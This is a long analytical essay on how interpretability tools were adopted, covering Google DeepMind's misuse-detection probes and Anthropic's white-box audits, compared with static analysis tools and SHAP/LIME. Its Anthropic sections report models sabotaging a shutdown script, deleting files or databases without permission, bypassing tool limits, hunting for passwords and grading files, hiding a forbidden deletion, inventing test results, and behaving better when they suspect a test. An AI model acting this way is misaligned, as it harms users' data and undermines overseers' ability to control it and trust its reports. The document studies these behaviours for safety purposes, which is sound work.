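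A cascade uses both kinds of detector and has two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the system treats the request as harmless. If the score is above the upper one, the system treats it as an attack. It asks the language model only about the requests in between. If one check by the language model costs 1, the average cost per request is

p + d

where p is the cost of the probe and d is the share of requests that go to the language model. With p at 0.0001, the costs are:

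| Requests sent to the language model | Average cost | Compared with checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0201 | about a fiftieth |
| 3% | 0.0301 | about a thirty-third |
| 8% | 0.0801 | about a twelfth |
| 100% | 1 | the same, without a probe |

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can make fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which corresponds to the first row. For the cascade with the fewest errors, they give the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Nearly all the cost comes from the language model in every case, so making the probe unsure less often would save much more than making it cheaper.

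The share in real use could be quite different. More than a third of the test prompts were attacks, but almost none are in ordinary traffic, so the share there depends mainly on how often the probe is unsure about harmless requests.

Consulting Flash less often could reduce errors, even though Flash alone did better than the probe, because the two make different mistakes. When the probe is very confident, it is sometimes right about requests that Flash would get wrong, so sending those requests to Flash adds errors. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with the more expensive Pro at every level of spending.

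### Why the probes shipped

The probes addressed a specific problem. Google DeepMind (2025) says in its Frontier Safety Framework that it applies safety measures before its models reach the levels of ability it considers critical. Training Gemini to refuse harmful requests wasn't reliable enough, and the company's Frontier Safety team was already building monitors for cyberattacks, so the interpretability researchers did not have to persuade anyone that such a monitor was needed.

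Someone was also responsible for getting the probes into use. A Google DeepMind recruitment post describes a new applied interpretability group, run day to day by Arthur Conmy, that would start with Conmy and one new employee. They would spend about half their time implementing existing methods, which would include some tedious engineering. Conmy had already worked on using activations to enforce less critical safety policies in Google's public models. For that project, engineers had to make activations available inside the highly optimised software that runs those models, and later projects could reuse that work. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name for adding probes to Gemini.

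The researchers could measure the probes' errors because security experts had labelled many of the requests. SAE researchers, by contrast, had spent months improving a measure that was hard to interpret. If a new SAE reconstructed the activations 5% more accurately, nobody could say what it could do that the old one couldn't.

Finally, the alternative to a probe was a language model, which was expensive to run. If language models had been almost free, a probe that made more errors than Flash would have been hard to justify. According to the recruitment post, the group should work on a different problem if a method that uses activations can't beat something as simple as changing the model's instructions. The comparison also includes side effects. A probe doesn't change the model's behaviour, whereas retraining the model to detect harmful requests might change its other answers.

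Google chose probes over SAEs because probes made fewer mistakes and were simpler. The conditions above don't explain that choice, since an SAE-based detector could have had the same problem to solve, owner, labelled requests and expensive alternative. But without the labelled requests and the comparison, the team might have gone on improving SAEs for another year without finding out that probes were better.

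The probes are past the trial stage, since they run in a product the public uses. It is harder to tell how much anyone acts on their results, because Kramár and colleagues don't report how many real requests the probes flag, how many of those flags are correct, or what happens to a request afterward. Their account also comes from people who built the probes, just as most of the evidence on static analysis comes from people who built the tools.

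### Detection without explanation

Some researchers would not call this interpretability, because a probe produces a score that doesn't help a person understand what the model was doing. In its recruitment post, the group accepts this point but says it doesn't want a definition to limit its work and is happy to use any method that works with a model's weights or activations.

The team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), saying it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a model and would judge its methods by whether they worked on concrete tasks. The team distinguishes using a model's internals from understanding them, and lists probes for misuse as an example of using them. Wiblin had already reported, in his introduction to a September 2025 podcast interview, that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

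The team also now tries the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which could have been a sign of dangerous self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. According to the statement, complicated methods are a particular burden in production, because "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it."

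*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this change, arguing that if researchers judge interpretability by the same tests as simpler methods, only work that passes those tests will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the team's statement added that the most important discoveries are often impossible to justify in advance, citing Newton and Darwin. The team agrees that some researchers should keep pursuing deep understanding, but thinks too many already do, because it is the work they enjoy most.

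The critics are right that comparing methods on detection can't show the value of an explanation. But the team's rule doesn't exclude explanations, since researchers can also test whether an explanation predicts what a model will do next. In a companion piece to the December statement, Google DeepMind's team also argues for a practical test. It says it can learn a great deal from whether people outside the field use a method, but only if they are judging the method and not adopting it because they find interpretability exciting.

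The lack of an explanation matters fairly little for harmful requests, because a language model or a person can read the request when the probe's result is uncertain. An explanation would still help when the probe is wrong, because researchers could see whether it had learned something irrelevant, as it might have done with the question marks. In that case, a method that tries to explain was useful for building the probe, which only detects harmful requests.

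The lack of an explanation would matter much more for deception, because a skilled lie may look like an honest answer and reading the conversation might not show whether an alarm was right. Nanda's team hopes to use probes as a first check for deception and sabotage that takes little compute, though it has found serious conceptual problems with the obvious ways of building them. In an earlier essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that looking inside a model can add a signal whose errors differ from those of other methods, but probably can't give high reliability. Such a signal can justify a closer investigation, but investigators will need another way to find out whether the model was lying.

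## Anthropic: examining a model's internals before release

Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to investigate its Claude models before release, whereas Google's probes screen users' requests. Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Many of these investigations concern a model's motives, such as whether a false answer was a mistake or a lie. Labelled examples are seldom available for such questions, so Anthropic usually can't measure its error rates as Google did.

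### White-box analysis in successive system cards

When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it described the model's system card as its first to include interpretability tests. In 2026 it did white-box analysis on at least seven more models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, covers the widest range of methods. By the time Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, one method had replaced most of the others in the published white-box results.

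In the table, steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in ordinary words.

| Model | White-box methods reported | What Anthropic examined |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | NLA, steering, estimates of which features caused an answer | Odd behaviour seen in testing, awareness of being tested |
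| Mythos Preview | SAE features, steering, patterns for emotions and personalities, the describing half of an NLA | Training transcripts, destructive actions, cover-ups, awareness of being tested |
| Opus 4.7 | Probing, as for Mythos Preview | Signs of concerning behaviour |
| Opus 5 | A Claude investigator with an NLA | Differences between internal signs and what the model wrote |
| Fable 5.1 | A Claude investigator with an NLA | The same, mostly in transcripts already flagged for bad behaviour |

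Anthropic also examined the internals of Fable 5, released in June, and reported signs that the model represented its own reckless actions as breaking the rules. The newest system card, for Fable 5.2, also has a white-box section, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

White-box analysis has therefore become routine at Anthropic, but the company has changed both its methods and what it reports. For example, it published how often Mythos Preview showed unspoken signs of recognising a test, but the white-box section for Fable 5.1 gives no such rate. That section also has no results from SAE features or steering, though Anthropic may still use both. A driver maker, by contrast, runs the same list of CodeQL searches on every driver, so results for different drivers are comparable.

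### Monitoring activations during training

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts, the records of the model working on practice tasks. It had already picked out SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating and distress, and it checked each transcript in four steps:

1. A program recorded the highest strength that each feature reached anywhere in the transcript.
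2. It flagged the transcript if that strength was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those with a dull explanation, such as a model reading about deception or writing a story about a liar.
4. Staff read the most worrying of the groups that remained.

The third step matters because each feature's threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If Anthropic had used 20 features that varied independently, the program would have flagged 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of ordinary transcripts, which is more than people could read. The system resembles Google's cascade, but Anthropic does not report how often Claude removed a transcript that people should have seen.

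In one of the three flagged episodes Anthropic describes, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. It eventually found them. In another, the model got around the limits on its tools to finish a task in a web browser, and features for snooping and bypassing security became active.

In the third episode, a bug in Anthropic's exercise left the model without a tool for deleting files that the task required it to delete, so it emptied them instead. As it emptied them, a feature that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions. An ordinary test of the result would have passed this episode, so the feature's activation was useful even though the model had done little wrong.

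Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring had found. It doesn't say how many transcripts it flagged, how many of those showed a real problem, or how many problems it fixed, so readers can't calculate the precision or the fix rate. It never used the activations themselves to reward or penalise the model. Doing so would have risked making them unreliable as an independent check.

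### Why a model destroys work without permission

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes deleted files nobody had asked them to delete, or changed a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong with it. Anthropic investigated what inside the model made such actions more likely, and this investigation is the most complete one in the Mythos Preview card.

The researchers collected cases of destructive actions from their colleagues' use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and repeatedly had the model continue from there. The model was less likely to do damage if it reasoned first.

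They then looked for patterns in the activations that affected this choice. To find the pattern for an emotion, they recorded the model's activations on stories about characters who felt it and contrasted these with other stories. In its simplest form, the calculation is

v = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

They found patterns for personalities in the same way, by prompting models to act as different characters. To steer the model, they added the pattern v to its activations a at every token:

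a′ = a + αv

A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative α weakens it. Strengthening "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model reason less and take more destructive actions, which the researchers had not expected. Strengthening frustration, paranoia, or a "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" personality had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that positive emotions lead the model to act immediately, while negative ones lead it to reason first.

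As a check, Anthropic used transcripts without steering to compare the activations just before destructive actions with those just before the model stopped to reason in otherwise similar situations. The calm patterns were stronger before destructive actions, and the negative and careful ones were weaker, as expected from the steering results.

This check shows that the effect also appears when no one tampers with the activations. But it isn't fully independent, because it uses the same patterns. If the "relaxed" pattern represents something else, such as a preference for short answers, both experiments would give the same results and the label would be wrong. The researchers also tried many patterns and reported the groups with reliable effects, so a repeat on new transcripts would make the result more convincing.

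Another experiment used a transcript in which the model searched for passwords it had not been given while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening the feature made the model attempt the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. In some other cases, a moderate increase produced more bad behaviour and a larger increase produced less. An engineer therefore can't assume that weakening a feature with an alarming label will make a model safer.

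Anthropic believes that destructive actions were much less common in the final version, but it doesn't credit this investigation with the improvement. The researchers had difficulty linking the changes in behaviour that training had caused to particular features. A plain text search of the training data for phrases and commands from the bad episodes worked better, and found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

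### Putting activations into words

An SAE feature is hard to use because someone has to work out what it means from the texts that activate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that produces sentences instead. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations from one token and writes a short text, and the reconstructor predicts the activations from that text alone. Both SAEs and NLAs are trained to reproduce the original activations closely, but an NLA passes the information through words instead of features.

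Researchers measure a reconstruction's quality by the share of the variation in activations that it captures. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This gave the NLA a readable style, but it may also have passed on some of Opus 4.5's guesses. Rearranging the explanations, paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code developed by the two copies.

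The researchers also tested whether the NLA's explanations describe something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended "had to grab it", and the NLA's explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited explanations back into activations. When they steered the model with the difference between the two, "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but the edit should not have had that effect if the explanation were unrelated to what the model was using.

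### False statements and cost

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements about the text were common in NLA explanations and did not become rarer with more training. For example, an explanation of the carrot couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Statements about the text's general theme were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and try to confirm anything important by another method.

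These tests cover only statements about the text, which anyone can check. The most important statements are about the model's reasoning, which has no independent record. The verbaliser is a language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activations don't contain. A simple probe has much less capacity to do this. The NLA may also miss information that a model can't express in words.

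Two methods disagreed about a Mythos Preview episode in which the model deleted a test file, although its instructions forbade changing such files, and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbaliser's explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for graders. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. That may be right, but the methods would also have disagreed if the verbaliser's mentions of a grader were repeated guesswork. Anthropic also didn't test whether these signs of a grader affected what the model did.

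The method is also expensive to train and run. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the earlier training on summaries. The NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain the activations at a single token, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. That would cost $200 at the price users pay for Fable 5.2's output, which is $40 per million tokens according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though Anthropic's own cost is probably lower.

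This limits where Anthropic can use NLAs. SAE features took little enough compute that Anthropic could use them to search Mythos Preview's training transcripts for problems. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave its NLA investigator transcripts that other monitoring had flagged because of the model's behaviour. An investigation that starts this way can explain bad behaviour, but it is unlikely to find a problem that has not yet affected behaviour.

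### Does a model behave well because it suspects a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Claude models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, but they may also recognise one without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, none of which mentioned a test, and on 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark. The figure for real conversations was under 1%.

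There is no ground truth for what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than on ordinary use, rose when they steered the model toward the idea of being tested, and tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to sound like they came from real users. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something related to suspicion, but the percentages are not exact. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one explanation mentioned a test, so sampling a different number of tokens would have given a different percentage.

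The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a scenario where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion. But even the explanations for tokens right beside that passage showed no sign of suspicion.

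Anthropic examined individual replies from Mythos Preview and found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of those from its automated safety tests. Another 9.4% were unclear. It found such signs in seven of about 2,700 replies from ordinary use by staff. A simpler probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

Anthropic then tested whether this awareness made the model look safer than it was. It weakened three related patterns in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated the safety tests, using random patterns as a control. Bad behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model helped users with more harmful requests. Deception changed little, and the model still behaved better overall than two unmodified earlier Claude models. This is probably the most useful white-box result in the card for judging the release, because it gives a rough estimate of an error in the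 other tests. But it only shows the effect of the patterns Anthropic weakened, and the model may have recognised tests in other ways.

### Auditing with and without the tools

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers first trained it on documents about an invented study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why it did so.

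The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models, not just list the model's strange habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
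|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Success rose | No reliable gain |
| Only the early data, including the invented study | No gain | No reliable gain |

In the last row, an ordinary search worked well by itself. The agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. They did worse with all the data because they expected the cause to be in later training stages and mostly looked there. NLAs were most useful when the agent had no documents to search, which could matter in a real audit if no particular document had caused the problem.

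With a success rate of 12–15%, most audits still failed. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. The researchers in this experiment could recognise a correct report because they knew the answer, but in a real audit somebody would have to pick it out from the wrong ones without knowing the answer.

The scoring may also have favoured NLAs slightly. The researchers designed both the method and the test, and they added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model because they thought earlier rules had undervalued it. The change was reasonable, and they finalised the rules before applying them to all the runs.

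The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether audits still need interpretability experts. The agent could read an NLA's sentences and act on them without a specialist to interpret them. But specialists had trained the NLA and decided which of the model's layers, or stages of processing, it should read. They chose a layer just before the middle because an earlier study of the same model had found relevant features there. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. With an unfamiliar model, nobody would have known which layer to choose.

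For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave much of the routine work to Claude. A Claude investigator read each transcript with the NLA and looked for places where the internal signs differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped these findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one case, the model had rewritten the computer opponent for a browser game and stated that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The claim was clearly false, because the session had no tools for running code. The NLA's explanation, that the model was making up the experiment, added evidence that the model had internally represented the claim as false as it wrote.

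### What the findings changed

The clearest case of white-box work helping researchers find the cause of a fault comes from the audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's explanations kept mentioning the language well before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as Russian. One such request mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

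A simple program that compared the language of each question and answer could have found the same examples, but someone would first have had to think of running it. The NLA's output suggested the idea, which the training data then confirmed. The paper doesn't report whether Anthropic removed the faulty examples, though the company would have had good reason to.

White-box work also helped researchers investigate whether Opus 4.6 had been dishonest. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have been deliberate deception about the calculator's result. The NLA's output indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and showed signs of deception only as the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but not planned to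 deceive anyone. A separate method, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an answer, confirmed that the model had relied more on its own earlier result than on the calculator's, but could not confirm the conclusion about intent.

Anthropic says it sometimes fixed problems that it found by monitoring Mythos Preview. This statement is the most direct evidence that white-box work changed a model's training. However, neither the Mythos Preview card nor the Fable 5.1 card reports a white-box finding that delayed, restricted or stopped a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but it attributes that decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

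The investigator found cases in which Fable 5.1 treated a scenario as fake and knowingly took an unauthorised action, and others in which it broke a rule and described this as routine. Anthropic noted that earlier models had shown similar problems and concluded that none of these cases indicated significant misalignment. That may well be correct, but Anthropic doesn't say in the white-box section what finding would have changed its conclusion. By the four levels of adoption, the analysis is routine and Anthropic has sometimes acted on it, but there is no sign that it is a release gate.

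Mowshowitz makes a broader complaint of this kind about how Anthropic decides whether a model has reached a new level of risk: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low for Fable 5.2, but wants Anthropic to say which results would have put the model over the threshold for biological risks. It would be reasonable to ask the same about white-box results.

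Outsiders also have few ways to check the findings. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google, but it assesses how open and verifiable the reporting is, not the models. Anthropic has released its NLA code and trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can test the method, but they can't repeat the Claude investigations without access to Claude's activations.

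## What decided adoption, and how far the pattern fits interpretability

Anthropic's white-box analysis became routine but did not become a release gate, and the older tools also reached different levels of adoption. The table compares the cases, with separate rows for a company's two attempts if their results differed.

| Case | Who reads the report, and when | How the reader checks it | Who pays | Expertise needed | Who wants the result | Level reached |
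|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverity's customers | Developers, usually after a nightly run | Follows a path through the code | The customer | Knowledge of the code | Often the buyer more than the developer | Run routinely, partly acted on |
| FindBugs at Google | Engineers, through a dashboard, bug reports or code review | Reads a few lines | Google | Little | Mainly the tool's own team | Run routinely, too seldom acted on to last |
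| Error Prone and Tricorder at Google | The author, during a build or code review | Reads a few lines | Google | Little | The author and reviewer | Acted on; compiler checks required |
| Infer overnight | A developer the Infer team chose, often long after the mistake | Follows a path | Facebook | Knowledge of old code | The Infer team | Run routinely, almost never acted on |
| Infer in code review | The author, during review | Follows a path | Facebook | Knowledge of one's own change | The author and reviewer | Acted on |
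| Zoncolan | Security engineers, and authors during review | Follows data through the code | Facebook | Security, for harder reports | Security engineers | Acted on |
| OSS-Fuzz | Maintainers, often soon after the mistake | Reruns the saved input | Google | Writing harnesses | Google, and some maintainers | Acted on |
| TLA+ at Amazon | Designers, often before coding | Follows the steps that break a rule | Amazon | Two to three weeks of learning | The designers | Acted on |
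| seL4's proof | The proof team | A computer checks every step | The project | Years of proof work | The project | Acted on, for one kernel |
| SDV for outside drivers | Driver makers, before certification | Follows a path | Driver makers | Little, since Microsoft wrote the rules | Microsoft | Required for some drivers, then retired |
| Proofs at Airbus | Developers, while writing each function | A computer checks every step | Airbus | 12 days of training | Airbus, to replace tests | Required |
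| SAEs at Google DeepMind | Researchers, during experiments | Often has no direct way | Google DeepMind | Interpretability research | The researchers | Tried |
| Probes at Google DeepMind | Software, as requests arrive | A person or language model can read the request | Google DeepMind | Specialists to build them | The safety team | Run routinely |
| White-box analysis at Anthropic | Claude and staff, during training and before release | Compares several methods | Anthropic | Specialists | Staff assessing the model | Run routinely, sometimes acted on |

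These cases are too few for statistics, and most of the failures come from companies that later succeeded. But one counterexample is enough to show that a factor can't guarantee adoption by itself.

### Years from prototype to routine use

The starting dates below mark the start of the research for Coverity, SDV and fuzzing. For the rest, they mark an early attempt to use or sell something researchers had already developed. *A couple billion lines of code later*, by Chou, Chelf and colleagues, dates the Stanford work behind Coverity to 1999.

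| Tool | Start | Later milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverity | Research, 1999 | On sale, 2002 | 3 |
| SDV | Research, 2000 | Gate for Microsoft's Windows 7 drivers, by 2009 | up to 9 |
| Fuzzing | University experiment, 1990 | Free service for open-source projects, 2016 | 26 |
| Static analysis at Google | First FindBugs attempt, 2006 | Tricorder in daily use, by 2015 | up to 9 |
| Infer | Company founded, 2009 | Facebook's code review, 2014 | 5 |
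| TLA+ at Amazon | First use, 2011 | Seven teams, by 2015 | up to 4 |
| Proofs at Airbus | First use, 2002 | Mandatory for new in-house avionics software, by 2020 | up to 18 |
| Probes at Google DeepMind | Comparison with SAEs, March 2025 | In public versions of Gemini, by January 2026 | under 1 |

Better detection explains only part of these delays. Coverage-guided fuzzers were a great improvement on fuzzers that used random characters, but Facebook didn't change Infer's analysis when it moved the tool into code review. Some of the delay came from buyers waiting for other buyers. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues write that their analyser became much easier to sell over the years, apparently because more customers knew someone who already used one.

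The probes took under a year to adopt, partly because they are simple, and partly because Google's engineers had already made Gemini's activations available and its safety team already wanted a monitor. Interpretability won't necessarily take decades to adopt just because fuzzing did.

### Which factors mattered

The false-positive rate is a poor guide to which tools succeeded. Infer's overnight reports met Coverity's accuracy target, but developers fixed almost none of them. At least 90% of SDV's reports were real, but Microsoft retired it. oVirt-engine's developers marked 44% of Coverity's alerts false but kept using the tool for nearly six years. False alarms did help end Google's use of FindBugs in code review, so accuracy matters, but it isn't enough if the people reading the reports have no reason to act on them.

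*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* lists six reasons why engineers ignore static analysis:

- The tool is slow or separate from their usual work.
- They can't act on the warning.
- They don't trust the results.
- The fault never causes trouble in practice.
- The repair is too expensive or risky.
- They don't understand the warning.

Fewer false alarms would directly help only with trust. The rest depend mostly on how much work the report causes and what the engineer gains from doing it. Adding the effort of a repair to the earlier formula for Facebook's tools gives a simple model. Reading a tool's reports is worthwhile for an engineer if

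p × (b − f) > t

where b is what a repair is worth to that engineer, f is the effort of making it, and p and t are again the tool's precision and the effort of checking a report. Suppose a repair is worth an hour to a developer but takes two hours, because the developer has to relearn old code and get a new change approved. Then b − f is negative, and even a tool with no false alarms isn't worth reading. If the repair and the check each take 15 minutes during code review, the tool is worthwhile as long as more than a third of its reports are real.

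Good timing mainly reduces f, but it doesn't guarantee success. FindBugs also ran in code review, where it sometimes mistook old warnings for new ones. Zoncolan's periodic runs found many severe problems without good timing, because security engineers were responsible for finding them.

Developers need less time to deal with a report that is easy to check, which probably helped OSS-Fuzz. But Facebook's developers acted on about half of RacerD's reports, even though sometimes neither the code's author nor the reviewer could tell whether a data race was real.

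A tool is more valuable to engineers who already want help with a problem. Amazon's engineers learned TLA+, which is much harder to use than FindBugs, because they had designs they were worried about. Coverity's easiest sale was to a group that had suffered badly from a particular bug the week before, provided the tool found that bug. If it didn't, the hundreds of other bugs it found hardly mattered. But people will also accept help they didn't ask for if it takes almost no effort, as most Google developers did with Error Prone's ready-made corrections.

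Expertise mattered more for spreading a tool than for starting to use it. Few people at Google knew how to write new checks for FindBugs, so the small BugBot team had to write them all. Google later built Refaster, which lets developers create a check from an example of the code before and after the correction. Amazon similarly turned to P after many engineers struggled with TLA+.

Funding affected adoption mainly where users had no money of their own, as with the volunteers in OSS-Fuzz. Google paid for both FindBugs and Tricorder, so funding can't explain why only Tricorder succeeded.

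A mandate can make people run a tool, but they may get a certificate without fixing the problems it finds. Mandates worked better where people already valued the result. Once Google's developers trusted Tricorder, some teams asked for their own most reliable checks to block faulty changes.

The pattern is that people act on a report when they can and when it is worth their while. This is close to saying that people use useful tools, and it comes from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it needs to be tested on a different case.

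### A test on SHAP and LIME

Many ordinary machine-learning teams, such as those building models to decide who gets a loan, use SHAP or LIME to explain their models' predictions. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, such as income and age, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. LIME makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model meant to approximate the original only for similar cases. Both can work without examining a model's internals, so they are related to interpretability but are not examples of it.

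If the pattern holds, the main users should be people who can change or reject a model, and they should prefer methods that are quick to run. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2020) found roughly this in interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Scores for each input's importance were by far the most popular explanations, and the most common kind used the same rule as SHAP. Most users were engineers checking their own models. The organisations seldom showed explanations to the people affected by the decisions.

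Demand for explanations was clearest in finance, because every model had to pass an internal audit. One organisation produced explanations of credit models for banks, whose risk analysts checked before launch that a model relied on the same facts a person would use. It had also tried LIME but found that its explanations often clashed with human intuition.

Similar methods also helped engineers find real faults. A company that analysed videos of drivers discovered that its detector for raised cheeks was responding to the mouth, since people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But its engineers could only examine one video at a time and found no useful way to combine the results from 100 million frames.

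More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding the training examples that most affected a prediction, but only one had put them into use. An insurer found them too slow. The functions also tended to pick out a few very unusual drivers who influenced every prediction, so a customer learned nothing about similar drivers.

Ordinary teams took several years to adopt LIME, which appeared in 2016, and SHAP, which appeared in 2017. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners knew little about toolkits for explanation and fairness before 2022. Since 2023, studies have described teams using SHAP and LIME and adapting them for their own audiences. Regulation and customer requests helped these teams get their managers' support. This fits the pattern, although most of the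 studies relied on interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

Familiarity also influenced which tool people chose. According to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), data scientists often don't know the newer methods or can't tell them apart, so they use an industry standard such as SHAP.

### Trusting charts that nobody understands

The pattern doesn't cover whether people use a tool correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes and charts explaining it. Some used SHAP, and others used a simpler kind of model that people can inspect directly. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made 38-year-olds look unusually rich. Only four of the 11 questioned this. One noticed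 the jump but decided that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it.

On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The researchers then surveyed 197 people and gave about half of them scrambled charts, which presented the least important inputs as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but the two groups did not differ detectably in how ready they thought it was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant.

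Kaur, Conrad and others later tested whether people would have done better without the tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 119 practitioners each answered five questions about a similar model:

| Help provided | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 59% | 20 minutes |
| Charts from a simpler model | 44% | 4 minutes |
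| SHAP charts | 42% | 5 minutes |
| Microsoft's interactive tool | 41% | 3 minutes |
| Google's interactive tool | 42% | 5 minutes |

Two of the five possible answers to each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%, and people with the tools did little better. The test may have been somewhat unfair, because the researchers designed one wrong answer to each question to look right on the charts. Participants also received the same gift card however long they took, so they had less reason to be careful than a team responsible for a real loan model. Still, the gap is large, and Deng and colleagues found the same kind of overtrust in several studies published between 2023 and 2025.

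Coverity's users often called a true report false when they didn't understand it, whereas these data scientists accepted charts they didn't understand. This may be because a bug report gives the reader more work, while a reassuring chart lets the reader finish. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but it fits the model, because someone who wants to release a product gains from a good result whether or not it is correct.

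People may therefore adopt a tool for approving things even if it doesn't work. Some of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed said explanations had become a box to tick. An interpretability team that examines a model just before release faces the same danger, especially if its colleagues hope to hear that nothing is wrong. Routine use would then be weak evidence that the analysis makes models safer.

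### Where the analogy breaks down

A fuzzer's user can confirm a crash by running the saved input. For loan models, organisations usually treat an expert's judgment as the ground truth because experts know which facts ought to matter, but nobody has comparable experience of what an honest model's activations should look like.

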